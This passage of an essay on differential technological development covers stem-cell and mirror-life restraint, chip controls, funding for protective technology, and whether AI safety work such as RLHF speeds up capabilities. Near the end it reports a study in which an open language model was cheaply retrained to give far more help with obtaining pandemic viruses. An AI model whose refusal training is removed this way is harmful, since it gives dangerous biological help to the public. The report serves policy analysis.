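The policy affected rich universities least. The 25 leading American universities lost about a third of their expected output on average but recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Other American institutions lost 46 per cent and recovered only partly. American scientists also worked with colleagues abroad, and their joint papers showed no further effect of the policy after 2001.

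*Growing Stem Cells* cannot fully separate the policy's effect from that of the uncertainty before it, because the fall began in 2001, when scientists spent months wondering what the new president would do. The result also depends on the comparison group. When the economists used other stem-cell research instead of RNA interference, they found a clear fall only in 2002 and 2003. They preferred RNA interference because scientists could easily move between types of stem-cell research, so the policy probably affected the other types too.

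In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) were more sceptical. They found a brief lag in the early 2000s but no significant overall effect. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells, and American scientists had contributed to 34 per cent of them. The American share was the same for papers on RNA interference and slightly lower, at 29 per cent, for other stem-cell research over the same period.

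Both studies found an early dip and a recovery, and they differ mainly on the size of the dip. This may be partly because Furman and colleagues counted every paper that cited the founding work, while Vakili and colleagues counted only papers about the cells themselves. Scientists published just 42 of those in the first five years, too few to measure a temporary dip very precisely.

On the larger estimate, the United States lost 51 per cent of one year's expected output, 59 per cent of two years' and 29 per cent of four years', or nearly three years of American research in total. Since the United States produced about a third of the papers, the world lost roughly one year of research during seven years of restriction. The actual delay was probably shorter than that, because the field was growing and could soon make up its early losses, and because foreign laboratories took over some of the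 work. If Vakili and colleagues are right, there was hardly any overall delay.

Stricter rules seem to have had more effect. Vakili and colleagues also looked at ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, where laws or cultural norms restricted the research more tightly, typically by making it illegal. These countries contributed to 28 per cent of other stem-cell papers but only 11 per cent of those on human embryonic stem cells. Some of the difference may reflect the attitudes behind the laws, since scientists who shared their country's ethical objections would have avoided the field anyway.

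But countries with flexible rules produced 54 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 43 per cent of other stem-cell papers. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil which suggest that some scientists there entered the wider field of regenerative medicine partly because American reluctance gave them an opening. Inside the United States, work moved to states that funded it, above all California. A national restriction can therefore change who does the research without much changing when the results arrive. For DTD, this may do more harm than good if the new leaders are less careful than the old ones.

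### Stopping before mirror life exists

By 2001, hundreds of scientists already wanted to use embryonic stem cells. Biologists have tried to act much earlier on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. In December 2024, an international group including two Nobel laureates warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and possibly plants, and could irreversibly disrupt ecosystems.

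Some of the scientists who issued the warning had spent years working towards the technology. The following year, members of the group reported in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, everyone who had been trying to create mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

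The restraint still appeared to be holding in 2026. Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* reports that no research group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), written for the US research organisation RAND, confirmed that nobody had created mirror life and estimated that it could be 10 to 30 years away.

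Governments have not yet made this restraint binding, and a global moratorium is still only a proposal. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to define "red lines" well before the technology becomes feasible. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) recommends negotiating an international code of conduct, along with voluntary commitments by scientists and funders.

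The case for not creating mirror bacteria is unusually easy to make, because few dangerous technologies can be separated so cleanly from useful ones. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that studies mirror proteins, told Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, and that the reverse is true of mirror bacteria. Scientists can therefore give up the bacteria and keep nearly all the benefits, including possible new medicines.

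Scientists still have to decide where research on mirror-image organisms should stop. Some would allow work on complex mirror-image parts of cells because these could simplify manufacturing, while others think such work would bring the dangerous organism too close. Oehm thinks the line should not be drawn just before the final bad outcome, because even a small violation would then put the world at risk. But drawing it earlier forbids more of the useful work. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. He and others argue in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that calls for a broad moratorium on early research are premature.

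The danger is also in dispute. The biochemist David Perrin told Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion is weak and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants to study these questions without creating mirror bacteria or anything close to them. A pause should leave time for this kind of work, because it will help people decide whether to keep, tighten or end the pause.

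So far the restraint has required little sacrifice, since nobody has had to withdraw a product or abandon a nearly finished discovery. Restraint will be harder if mirror life becomes feasible, and the scientists who gave the warning say that self-restraint won't be enough by then. But they have an advantage over regulators of established technologies, because no industry depends on mirror life yet.

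### Grace's argument about AI

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts wrote that people worried about AI had mostly not considered slowing it. She thought they were applying a double standard. They were willing to spend decades on an extraordinarily ambitious attempt to design a safe superintelligence, but dismissed attempts to slow AI because coordinating many people would be difficult. She did not claim to know that slowing AI was right, but thought the first guess should be a strong "probably" and that people should examine the options before rejecting them.

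One of her explanations is that people treat every force as either zero or unlimited. If they can't stop AI forever, they conclude that they can't delay it at all, and if a regulation won't catch every dangerous project, they call it worthless. She thinks this is a bad habit because real effects usually fall in between. The calculation with 100 laboratories illustrates this for imperfect bans.

Grace also lists technologies that people have slowed despite their apparent economic value, among them nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human genetic engineering. Even when nobody is trying to slow a technology, people can be slow to pursue its benefits. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939, although bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This delay counts against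 the claim by Barnett and his co-authors that someone usually makes an invention soon after it becomes possible.

Her list shows that people do slow technologies, but it doesn't establish that doing so is wise. It includes a US ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. If an earlier vaccine would have worked, regulators delayed a protective technology and many people died who could have been saved.

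The usual objection is that a country or company that slows down will lose to a less careful rival. Grace answers with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build, and building uses up one unit. If only one builds, that player takes everything the other owns, worth ten units. In this ordinary arms race, each player does better by building, whether or not the other builds. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything both players own.

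If that chance is 50 per cent, a player who builds alone loses one unit on average, so it is better to hold back if the other player holds back. If the other player builds, it is better to build too. With her figures, the best strategy depends on the chance of destruction:

| Chance that building destroys everything | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Always build |
| 45% to 90% | Do what the other player does |
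| Above 90% | Never build |

Grace says her figures are made up and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If destruction means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold drops from 45 per cent to about 8 per cent, which is within the range of AI researchers' median estimates given earlier. The upper threshold stays at 90 per cent, because in this game a second builder adds no danger.

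So two rivals that both fear AI moderately could each prefer that neither builds it, and neither would gain by breaking an agreement not to. But each would start building if it expected the other to. The problem is then one of trust and verification, which is hard, but easier than persuading rivals to act against their own interests. A rival that thinks the danger is small will race regardless, so two governments may fail to agree simply because they estimate the risk differently.

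### Slowing a field, a rival or one capability

Since Grace wrote, politicians and companies have tried or proposed several kinds of slowing. These have different effects on the order in which dangers and protections arrive, so it helps to distinguish them.

US controls on computer chips target particular rivals. They rely on a bottleneck, the Dutch company ASML, which has nearly a monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. According to Nielsen, the United States pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict its sales to China, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2024. People in the industry told him that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks doing so might take a competitor well over a decade. Unlike the encryption code of the 1990s, these machines can't be sent over the internet.

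Chinese laboratories could, however, rent computing power over the internet from data centres in other countries without importing the chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

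Unnamed sources told The Business Times (2026), for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. This is a worst-case forecast for one company, and the rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

Slowing Moonshot does not slow AI as a whole if the most advanced laboratories are elsewhere. The dangerous capability arrives at nearly the same time, but fewer groups have it at first. This can still help, but only if the leaders use their larger lead for safety work. They have less reason to hurry when their nearest rival is further behind, and defenders have longer before the capability spreads. The stem-cell case also suggests a drawback, since a restriction may encourage the country it excludes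 to build its own industry.

A proposed law would slow the whole field of AI, at least in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

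The precursor clause follows Oehm's advice not to draw the line just before the worst outcome. It also has the same difficulty that mirror biologists face, on a far larger scale, because the traits that might lead to superintelligence also make ordinary AI systems useful. By Sandberg's conditions, a field-wide ban on AI is helped by data centres being expensive and visible, but hindered by enormous demand and the number of governments that would have to agree. An American ban without foreign partners could move the work abroad, as the stem-cell limits did.

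Moonshot itself took a much narrower step before releasing its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

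The removal doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. A more capable model can apparently do much of this work without being trained on it directly. An attacker who had an older Kimi model would still gain a great deal by switching to the new one.

Removing one capability still has practical advantages. A company can do it alone, without a treaty or a new law, and customers keep nearly everything else they want from the model. However, it hinders defenders who use the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems. On present evidence, it is an easy way to gain a little time, but it would have to work much better to change whether attackers or defenders get a powerful new tool first.

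### When delay is an option, and how long it must last

These cases suggest some questions for anyone who is considering a restraint:

1. Is there a bottleneck, such as a rare material, a large factory or a single supplier? If people can copy the technology as easily as a computer file, a ban will probably fail.
2. How badly do people want it? Low demand has protected the bans on cloning and blinding lasers. If demand is high, a safer substitute may achieve more than enforcement.
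3. Who could take over the work? If well-funded laboratories elsewhere can continue, a restriction by one country may only move it.
4. How much harm can one violation do? If a single leak could be catastrophic, a leaky ban only buys time, and somebody needs a plan for using it.
5. Can the rule separate the danger from the benefits? This is fairly easy for mirror bacteria and mirror medicines, and much harder for general AI.
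6. Will protective research continue? A ban that also stops the people studying the danger may leave the world no safer when it ends.

If the answers are favourable, the remaining question is how long the delay has to last. Suppose a danger will arrive *g* years before the protection against it, and each year without protection causes expected harm of *E*. Each year of delay costs *c* in lost benefits and enforcement, and reaching agreement on the restriction has a one-time cost of *F*. Delaying the danger by a year also delays the protection by a fraction *s* of a year, because the two depend on some of the same research.

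A delay of *D* years then prevents (1 − *s*)*D* years of unprotected danger, and it pays for itself once *D* exceeds

*F* / [*E*(1 − *s*) − *c*].

If *E*(1 − *s*) is no larger than *c*, no delay is long enough. The longest useful delay is *g*/(1 − *s*), because the protection is ready by then and further delay has only downsides.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive four years before its remedy and cause an expected $5 billion of harm in each year without the remedy. Each year of delay costs $2 billion, and reaching an agreement to delay costs $3 billion.

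| Effect of the restriction on protective work | Delay needed to break even | Best delay | Net gain at best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*s* = 0) | 1 year | 4 years | $9 billion |
| Half a year lost per year of delay (*s* = 0.5) | 6 years | 8 years | $1 billion |
| 0.6 years or more lost per year of delay | Never breaks even | None | None |

The same restriction can be well worth imposing or not worth it at all, depending on how much protective research it spares. A government also has to judge a restriction by the delay it achieves, not by how long the rules are in force. On the rough estimate above, seven years of limits on American stem-cell research delayed the world's research by about a year at most, so each year of delay required about seven years of restriction or more.

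The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily. If somebody would cause a catastrophe as soon as the technology arrived, a delay shorter than *g* would only postpone it, and the restriction would have to last until the protection was ready. Nobody knows how long it would take to develop a reliable defence against mirror bacteria, so the signatories of the Asilomar statement set no end date for their restraint and made lifting it depend on convincing evidence of safety.

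## Speeding up protective technology: does this part do all the work?

A delay helps only if somebody uses the time to build protection, and a funder can pay for protection whether or not anyone agrees to a delay. This makes speeding up protective technology the more attractive half of differential technological development (DTD). But critics can object that if slowing is usually infeasible, DTD amounts to "fund good things", which nearly every funder believes they already do.

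### When "fund good things" gives a different answer

Differential technological development would not change the decisions of a foundation that already counted every consequence of every project, including the effect on future disasters. But a real foundation is more likely to use a narrower measure, such as lives saved from existing diseases, which omits a project's effect on the order in which technologies arrive.

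The two pieces of advice differ most over timing. If a better treatment for arthritis arrives a year sooner, patients get an extra year of relief, whatever else happens. The value of bringing protection forward depends on when the danger arrives. Suppose a dangerous technology is ten years away and its remedy is twelve years away. Speeding up the remedy by one year removes one of the two unprotected years, and speeding it up by two removes both. A third year adds nothing. If the remedy was going to arrive in year eight anyway, speeding it up adds no protection against this danger, however good the remedy is.

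Nobody knows exactly when a danger or its remedy will arrive, so a funder has to guess how likely the remedy is to be late. A foundation that simply funds good things has no reason to make that guess. Toby Ord drew a similar distinction in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021). He said that discovering everything that can be known would be a fantastic achievement, but that exactly when people did it wouldn't matter. But if a catastrophe threatens in the next thirty years, people who live later can't prevent it.

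### What the defenders concede

In his book *The Precipice*, Ord presents speeding up protective technologies as a fallback that may lower the danger if preventing a risky technology is too difficult. In the interview, he conceded that this is "a very general idea" and that finding examples is a big question.

His example was metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample, whether it comes from the patient, a virus or a bacterium. He thought a mature version might cost about £100 per sample. If doctors in Wuhan had used it on a patient they couldn't diagnose, he said, they could have learned within a day that the patient had an unknown virus related to SARS.

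Ord and his interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, wondered whether technologies that gather information tend to be more protective than those that act on the world. Sequencing reads genes without changing them, and tools for explaining AI systems reveal what a system is doing without making it more powerful. The rule is useful for generating ideas, but surveillance also gathers information, and Sandberg expects cheap sequencing to make it nearly impossible for people to keep their own genomes private.

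Like Aird, Sandberg thinks it is politically easier to accelerate technology than to restrict it, but he qualifies this in two ways. Established industries often fight new technology, as the dairy industry did when it helped get margarine banned in Canada from 1886 to 1949. Acceleration also loses its political advantage when people think they are competing for a fixed sum. A health ministry that cuts cancer research to pay for broad vaccines will meet as much resistance as if it had only made the cut.

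Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, argues for speeding up safety because most risky technologies are also extremely valuable, so people should want to have them, but safely. He objects to justifying it on the grounds that prevention is too hard. He also thinks technology tends to create safety when people consciously aim for it, and tends to create risk when they pursue only power, speed or efficiency. If he is right, a funder can't expect protection as a by-product of funding good things in general.

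Ord's and Crawford's reasons lead to different advice in some cases. If somebody invented a cheap and reliable way to enforce bans, Ord's reason for settling for acceleration would no longer apply, but Crawford's would still apply. Crawford's reason is weak for mirror bacteria, because people could get nearly all the benefits of mirror-image biology without creating the bacteria.

### Evidence that governments can steer invention

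This matters only if money or rules can bring a chosen technology forward. The best-known crash programmes are a poor guide to whether they can. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each sped up their goal by a decade or more, but both grew out of superpower rivalry and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

He prefers the example of solar power. *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, likewise treats low-emission technology as the precedent for DTD. Supporters of solar power intended it to replace fossil fuels, first because they feared those would run out and later because of pollution and climate change. For a long time solar electricity was too expensive to compete, but the price of solar modules fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever shipped doubled. At that rate, ten doublings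 increase the total about a thousandfold and cut the price by 89 per cent.

Under this pattern, each doubling requires buyers to purchase twice as many modules as the previous one, at a price 20 per cent lower, so it costs them 1.6 times as much. The eleventh doubling costs about 110 times as much as the first but lowers the price by the same percentage. A government that wants to bring down the price of a protective technology therefore gets the most for its money by buying before there is much of a market, for much the same reason that a few extra researchers matter more in a small field.

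The solar figures don't prove that purchases caused the fall. Sales and technical knowledge grew over the same decades, and some of the improvement might have come from research that would have happened anyway. Sandberg also mentions survivorship bias, since people are more likely to draw these curves for products that succeeded.

Car patents provide a better test, because companies sell in different countries and so face different taxes and rules. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2016 that when fuel prices were 10 per cent higher, car companies and their suppliers filed about 10 per cent more patents on clean technology, such as electric and hydrogen vehicles, and about 6 per cent fewer on combustion engines.

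Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, studied the years 2000 to 2016 and separated fuel taxes from the rest of the fuel price. They measured the strictness of each country's emission standards by how much the average manufacturer had to cut its cars' emissions per year before the next target took effect. They counted only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, which excludes most trivial ones.

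| Change in policy | Clean-car patents | Combustion-engine patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel tax 10% higher | Almost 3% more | No clear effect |
| Emission standards stricter by one standard deviation | 11% more | No clear effect |

Standards mainly affected electric and hydrogen vehicles, while the effect of fuel taxes on those technologies taken separately was too uncertain to detect. Rozendaal and Vollebergh also estimated that clean patents would have risen by about 20 per cent if every country in their sample had adopted in 2017 a target of zero emissions from new cars by 2035. Governments would have had to raise fuel taxes by 67 per cent to get the same result.

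The results in the right-hand column are mixed for DTD. Governments sped up the substitute without first getting anyone to stop work on the old technology. But work on combustion engines continued, partly because manufacturers could meet every standard announced in those years without building any electric cars. A patent is also only an early step towards lower emissions.

The car studies also weaken the idea that acceleration is enough on its own, since fuel taxes and emission standards are restraints. They make dirty cars more expensive to run or harder to sell, and companies respond by inventing cleaner ones. So some of the best evidence for speeding up a protective technology comes from cases where governments were restraining the harmful one.

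### What larger markets do for vaccines

Vaccines provide evidence from a case where no rival product was restricted. Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* examines three changes in US policy that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. In 1986 the government took over most of the risk of lawsuits about several childhood vaccines. In 1991 it recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and in 1993 Medicare, public insurance for older people, began to cover flu vaccination in full. Officials made these changes to get existing vaccines to more people, not to encourage research, so Finkelstein could treat any extra research as a response to the larger market.

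She compared these six diseases with others that the policies did not affect, using trials that began between 1983 and 1999. The policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in new clinical trials for the affected diseases, starting about a year later. An extra dollar of expected yearly sales led to about 6 cents of yearly investment. According to her earlier working paper, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, this extra investment made up 70 per cent of all later investment in vaccines against the affected diseases.

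However, Finkelstein found no increase in animal testing or patents. Her data on those earlier stages were weaker, so she may have missed an increase, but companies seem to have responded mainly by taking existing ideas into human trials. All six diseases already had vaccines. For most of them, she judged the extra research socially wasteful because companies were competing for each other's customers without making people much healthier. In one case, the new research was worth more than the extra vaccinations the policy was meant to produce.

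Later evidence on larger drug markets is mixed. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* reports that drug research in China rose after a change in insurance coverage, especially among domestic companies. But economists found no similar response when the United States extended Medicaid, its insurance scheme for people on low incomes.

A funder can also promise a market directly. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries if manufacturers agreed to keep supplying them at no more than $3.50 a dose. The first two companies to sign, GSK and Pfizer, already had vaccines on the market or close to it. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, did not have a qualifying vaccine until about ten years later. As in Finkelstein's study, the promise of sales was probably better at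 getting nearly finished products to people than at starting new research.

In all these cases, somebody could measure progress, such as by the price of a solar module, grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre or doses delivered. The technology already existed in some form, and governments provided a lot of money or could compel companies to act. A vaccine against viruses that nobody has engineered yet has few of these advantages. It may need years of basic research, and in Finkelstein's data larger markets did little to encourage such research. Nobody can promise to buy the vaccine until there is an agreed way to tell whether it works.

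### Where the market already supplies safety

A funder who can speed up protection still needs to know which kind to fund. Nielsen offers an answer with what he calls the safety loop. Companies have a strong reason to remove a danger that harms their customers quickly and visibly. But when the harm comes late, falls on other people or is hard to measure, customers don't demand protection, so companies supply too little of it.

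Nielsen's best example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three of them crashed in the first year, and the aircraft's reputation never really recovered. Other manufacturers paid close attention and quickly learned to build safer jets. Nielsen thinks Boeing's recent problems, which people sometimes raise as an objection, support his argument, because even incidents in which nobody dies now get extensive coverage. Carmakers face much less scrutiny, and cars are much more dangerous. Flying is safe partly because governments investigate crashes and certify aircraft, but also because airlines and manufacturers would lose a great deal of business if they ignored safety.

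CFCs illustrate both sides of the argument. Buyers could see the danger of the poisonous refrigerants that CFCs replaced, but not the damage that CFCs did to the ozone layer. Governments eventually had to deal with that damage by treaty.

The safety loop helps answer the objection that DTD only tells people to fund good things. Safer aircraft are clearly good, and much of aircraft safety engineering is protective technology by Sandbrink and colleagues' definitions. But a foundation that pays for it will mostly replace money that manufacturers would have spent anyway.

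Suppose a protective device costs *C* and prevents harm worth *B*, and the buyer receives a share *a* of that benefit. The buyer will pay for it only if *aB* is greater than *C*, but society gains whenever *B* is greater than *C*. A funder should therefore look for devices that are worth their cost to society but not to the buyer.

Indoor air cleaning removes airborne germs with filters, ventilation or ultraviolet light. In an invented example, it costs an office landlord $10,000 a year and prevents $40,000 worth of illness. Most of that benefit goes to employees, visitors and the people they would have infected at home. If the landlord receives a tenth of it, or $4,000, she won't buy the equipment. A subsidy of just over $6,000 a year would persuade her, and so would a building code that required clean air. Research and early purchases could also lower the cost to below $4,000. If the equipment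 followed the same price curve as solar modules, this would take slightly more than four doublings of total output.

The landlord would be even more reluctant if the main benefit were protection from a pandemic that may not come for thirty years. A hospital would have a similar reason to hesitate over Ord's sequencing test. Sequencing samples from 10,000 patients with puzzling illnesses would cost the hospital £1 million and might reveal nothing new. If the hospital did find a dangerous virus, most of the benefit would go to people who will never be its patients.

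In an essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants people to build defensive technologies and make money from them. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) replies that the companies behind the Covid-19 vaccines received almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. He likes Buterin's vision but thinks it leaves open how to make safety more profitable than it is now.

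Public funding for broad vaccines has been unsteady. In May 2025 the US health department announced $500 million for a vaccine platform that uses inactivated whole viruses and should protect against entire families of dangerous viruses. In August it began to wind down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the quickly designed kind that many people received against Covid-19. If the department spends the money for the new platform over five years, it will spend $100 million a year. By Finkelstein's ratio, companies would invest that much themselves only if they expected another $1.7 billion in annual sales.

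So the market undersupplies this protection, and a government can plausibly fill part of the gap. But a funder also has to judge whether the technology can solve the problem, because the market can also undersupply technology that would not work.

### Conditions for a technical fix

Sandberg takes three conditions for this from the science-policy scholars Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson. First, the technology should embody most of the link between cause and effect, so that using it solves the problem without depending on many other people's behaviour. Second, people should be able to agree on whether it has worked. Third, research should improve an existing standard technology, because wholly new tools may take too long or never arrive.

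When people worry about a harm because it is irreversible, finding a way to reverse it is a particularly direct fix. Sandberg mentions Safe Genes, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that looked for ways to block or undo gene editing and to clean up "spills" of engineered organisms.

The table applies the conditions to four technologies that might protect against pandemics. The ratings are rough judgements.

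| Technology | Acts directly on the danger? | Easy to tell whether it works? | Improves something that exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air cleaning | Yes, for airborne germs | Partly, since germs in the air are easier to count than infections prevented | Yes |
| Vaccine against a whole class of viruses | Yes | Partly, since some of the viruses don't exist yet | Partly |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Partly, since buyers may find a supplier that doesn't screen | Partly, by placing disguised test orders | Yes |
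| Metagenomic sequencing | No, since somebody has to act on the warning | Yes | Yes |

Air cleaning is the strongest candidate here, although a universal vaccine sounds more impressive. Sequencing also does well, but its warnings protect people only if officials act on them. Screening DNA orders builds on an existing system, but Sandberg says it needs to do more than compare orders with a list of known pathogens, and machines that let laboratories make their own DNA will require a different safeguard.

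A funder can also use the conditions to decide what to pay for next. A foundation that likes air cleaning but doubts the measurements could pay for trials that count infections before it subsidises equipment. If the weak point of sequencing is the response, a plan for who will act on an alarm may be more useful than a cheaper machine.

### How a speed-up can fail

A protective technology can exist and still reach people too late to protect them. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an online post in favour of fast progress, assumed that people would be safe if they discovered a danger and its antidote at the same time. A commenter objected that discovering something is different from deploying it. A single use of a dangerous technology in one place may be enough to cause harm, while the protection may have to be everywhere all the time.

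The post's author replied that the outcome depends on relative cost. If a virus costs an attacker $5 per infection, people may need a vaccine at $1 a dose or masks at 50 cents each. This is a useful correction, but total cost matters as well as cost per unit. An attacker who infects 1,000 people at that price spends $5,000, whereas vaccinating a city of a million people in advance costs $1 million, and the virus may keep spreading at no further cost to the attacker. So a funder who wants to speed up protection may need to pay for factories, stockpiles and delivery as well as research.

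People may also refuse to use the protection. In the 1960s the US government ordered locks that would prevent anyone from launching nuclear weapons without a code. According to Sandberg, the military resented the locks and for years was slow to install them, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. He quotes a security engineers' saying that security should be "built in, not bolt-on". For DTD, this means a safety technology can come too late even before the danger arrives, because the designers of the risky technology may already have made choices that leave no good place for it.

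For some dangers there may be no adequate protection to speed up. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make once people knew how. If such recipes exist, he thinks the only sensible defence is for nobody to learn them. In these cases, acceleration can't replace restraint, the other half of DTD.

Protection can also encourage people to take more risks. *Beyond Defensive Technology* gives the example of countries that start more wars because they have better bunkers. Suppose a technology prevents a fraction *r* of the harm from each risky act, and people respond by doing *m* times as many. Total harm is multiplied by *m*(1 − *r*), so it still falls as long as *m* is less than 1/(1 − *r*). A vaccine that halves the harm from laboratory accidents would lose its benefit if scientists did twice as much dangerous research,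 and one that prevents 90 per cent of the harm would lose it if they did ten times as much.

The formula suggests that very effective protection is usually safe from this problem, while weak protection that makes people feel secure could do more harm than good. But it assumes that each risky act does limited damage. A government with good bunkers might start only one extra war, and that war might be nuclear. *Beyond Defensive Technology* therefore proposes designing protection that works only for defence, such as bunkers that destroy themselves if the country that owns them starts an illegitimate war. Governments seem unlikely to agree to this, and enemies seem unlikely to agree on who started the war. A funder can more easily choose protection that gives its owner no advantage over anyone else. Clean indoor air, for instance, protects a country's people from a natural outbreak or somebody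 else's attack, but gives the government little reason to start a war.

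## AI research as a test: can safety work be kept ahead of capability?

Better air filters don't help anyone engineer a virus, but AI safety research is harder to separate from the danger it addresses. A method that makes a system do what people want also makes it more useful, and useful systems attract money for building stronger ones. Progress in what AI systems can do that results from safety work is called capability spillover. Supporters of DTD apply it to AI more than to any other technology, yet a grant for AI safety may bring both the protection and the danger forward, so the funder needs to know which one it advances more.

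### The dispute over human feedback

Much of the argument about spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano helped develop it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as a step towards alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

Christiano (2023) defended that decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Most machine-learning researchers he had talked to before 2017 thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper problems, such as how badly people judge the consequences of an action. He thought somebody had to build the basic version before anyone could study how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also build on that version.

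Critics replied that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The commenter guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra money would be 2 to 5 per cent of that year's total.

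Christiano thought ChatGPT surprised people mainly because they hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and because OpenAI had made this one easy to talk to. He argued that training it on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have noticed the progress by the time GPT-4 came out anyway. He guessed that his own work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.

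They are also compatible with Dafoe's guess that safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a few years. A method can arrive years early and barely change the date of powerful AI if companies have other methods that work nearly as well. But this defence also weakens the case for the research. If somebody else would soon have developed RLHF, Christiano's team did little harm by developing it but also gave safety researchers only a short head start. His critic complained that people who worked on RLHF had argued both that others would do the work anyway and that their own contribution made a difference.

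The harm from losing a few days depends on when they are lost. Christiano thought that bringing a moment like ChatGPT's release forward by a week did little harm, because hardly anyone in 2018 was doing work that reduced the risk from AI. This is right if safety research grows in response to AI progress. Everything then happens a week earlier, including the growth of safety research, and the world loses only an early week in which little safety work was being done. But some preparation, such as training students or passing laws, takes the same time however fast AI advances. That preparation loses the week just before the dangerous system arrives, when a week may be worth much more.

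In the scenario Gan modelled, a month of safety research at that late stage removes 8.3 per cent of the remaining danger. At that rate, a project that brings the danger forward by four days has to cut it by about 1 per cent to break even, and one that brings it forward by six months has to cut it by about 40 per cent. It is easy to believe that RLHF cut the danger by 1 per cent and much harder to believe that it cut it by 40 per cent. Whether RLHF reduced the danger overall therefore depends mostly on how far it brought the danger forward, which nobody has measured.

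### Nielsen's objection to alignment work

Nielsen has a broader objection that doesn't depend on how important RLHF was. In 2024 he counted successful alignment work as DTD, while noting that some of it had plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argued that researchers were wrong to treat control of the machines as the central problem. He thinks the main danger is the power a superintelligent system would give to whoever used it, because anyone who understands biology well enough to design new therapies also understands a good deal about designing viruses.

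A company can train its own model to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo such training or build models without it. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model so that it gave far more help with obtaining pandemic viruses. Alignment work therefore protects people less than it seems to. It also makes AI easier to sell, which hastens the discovery of dangerous technologies.

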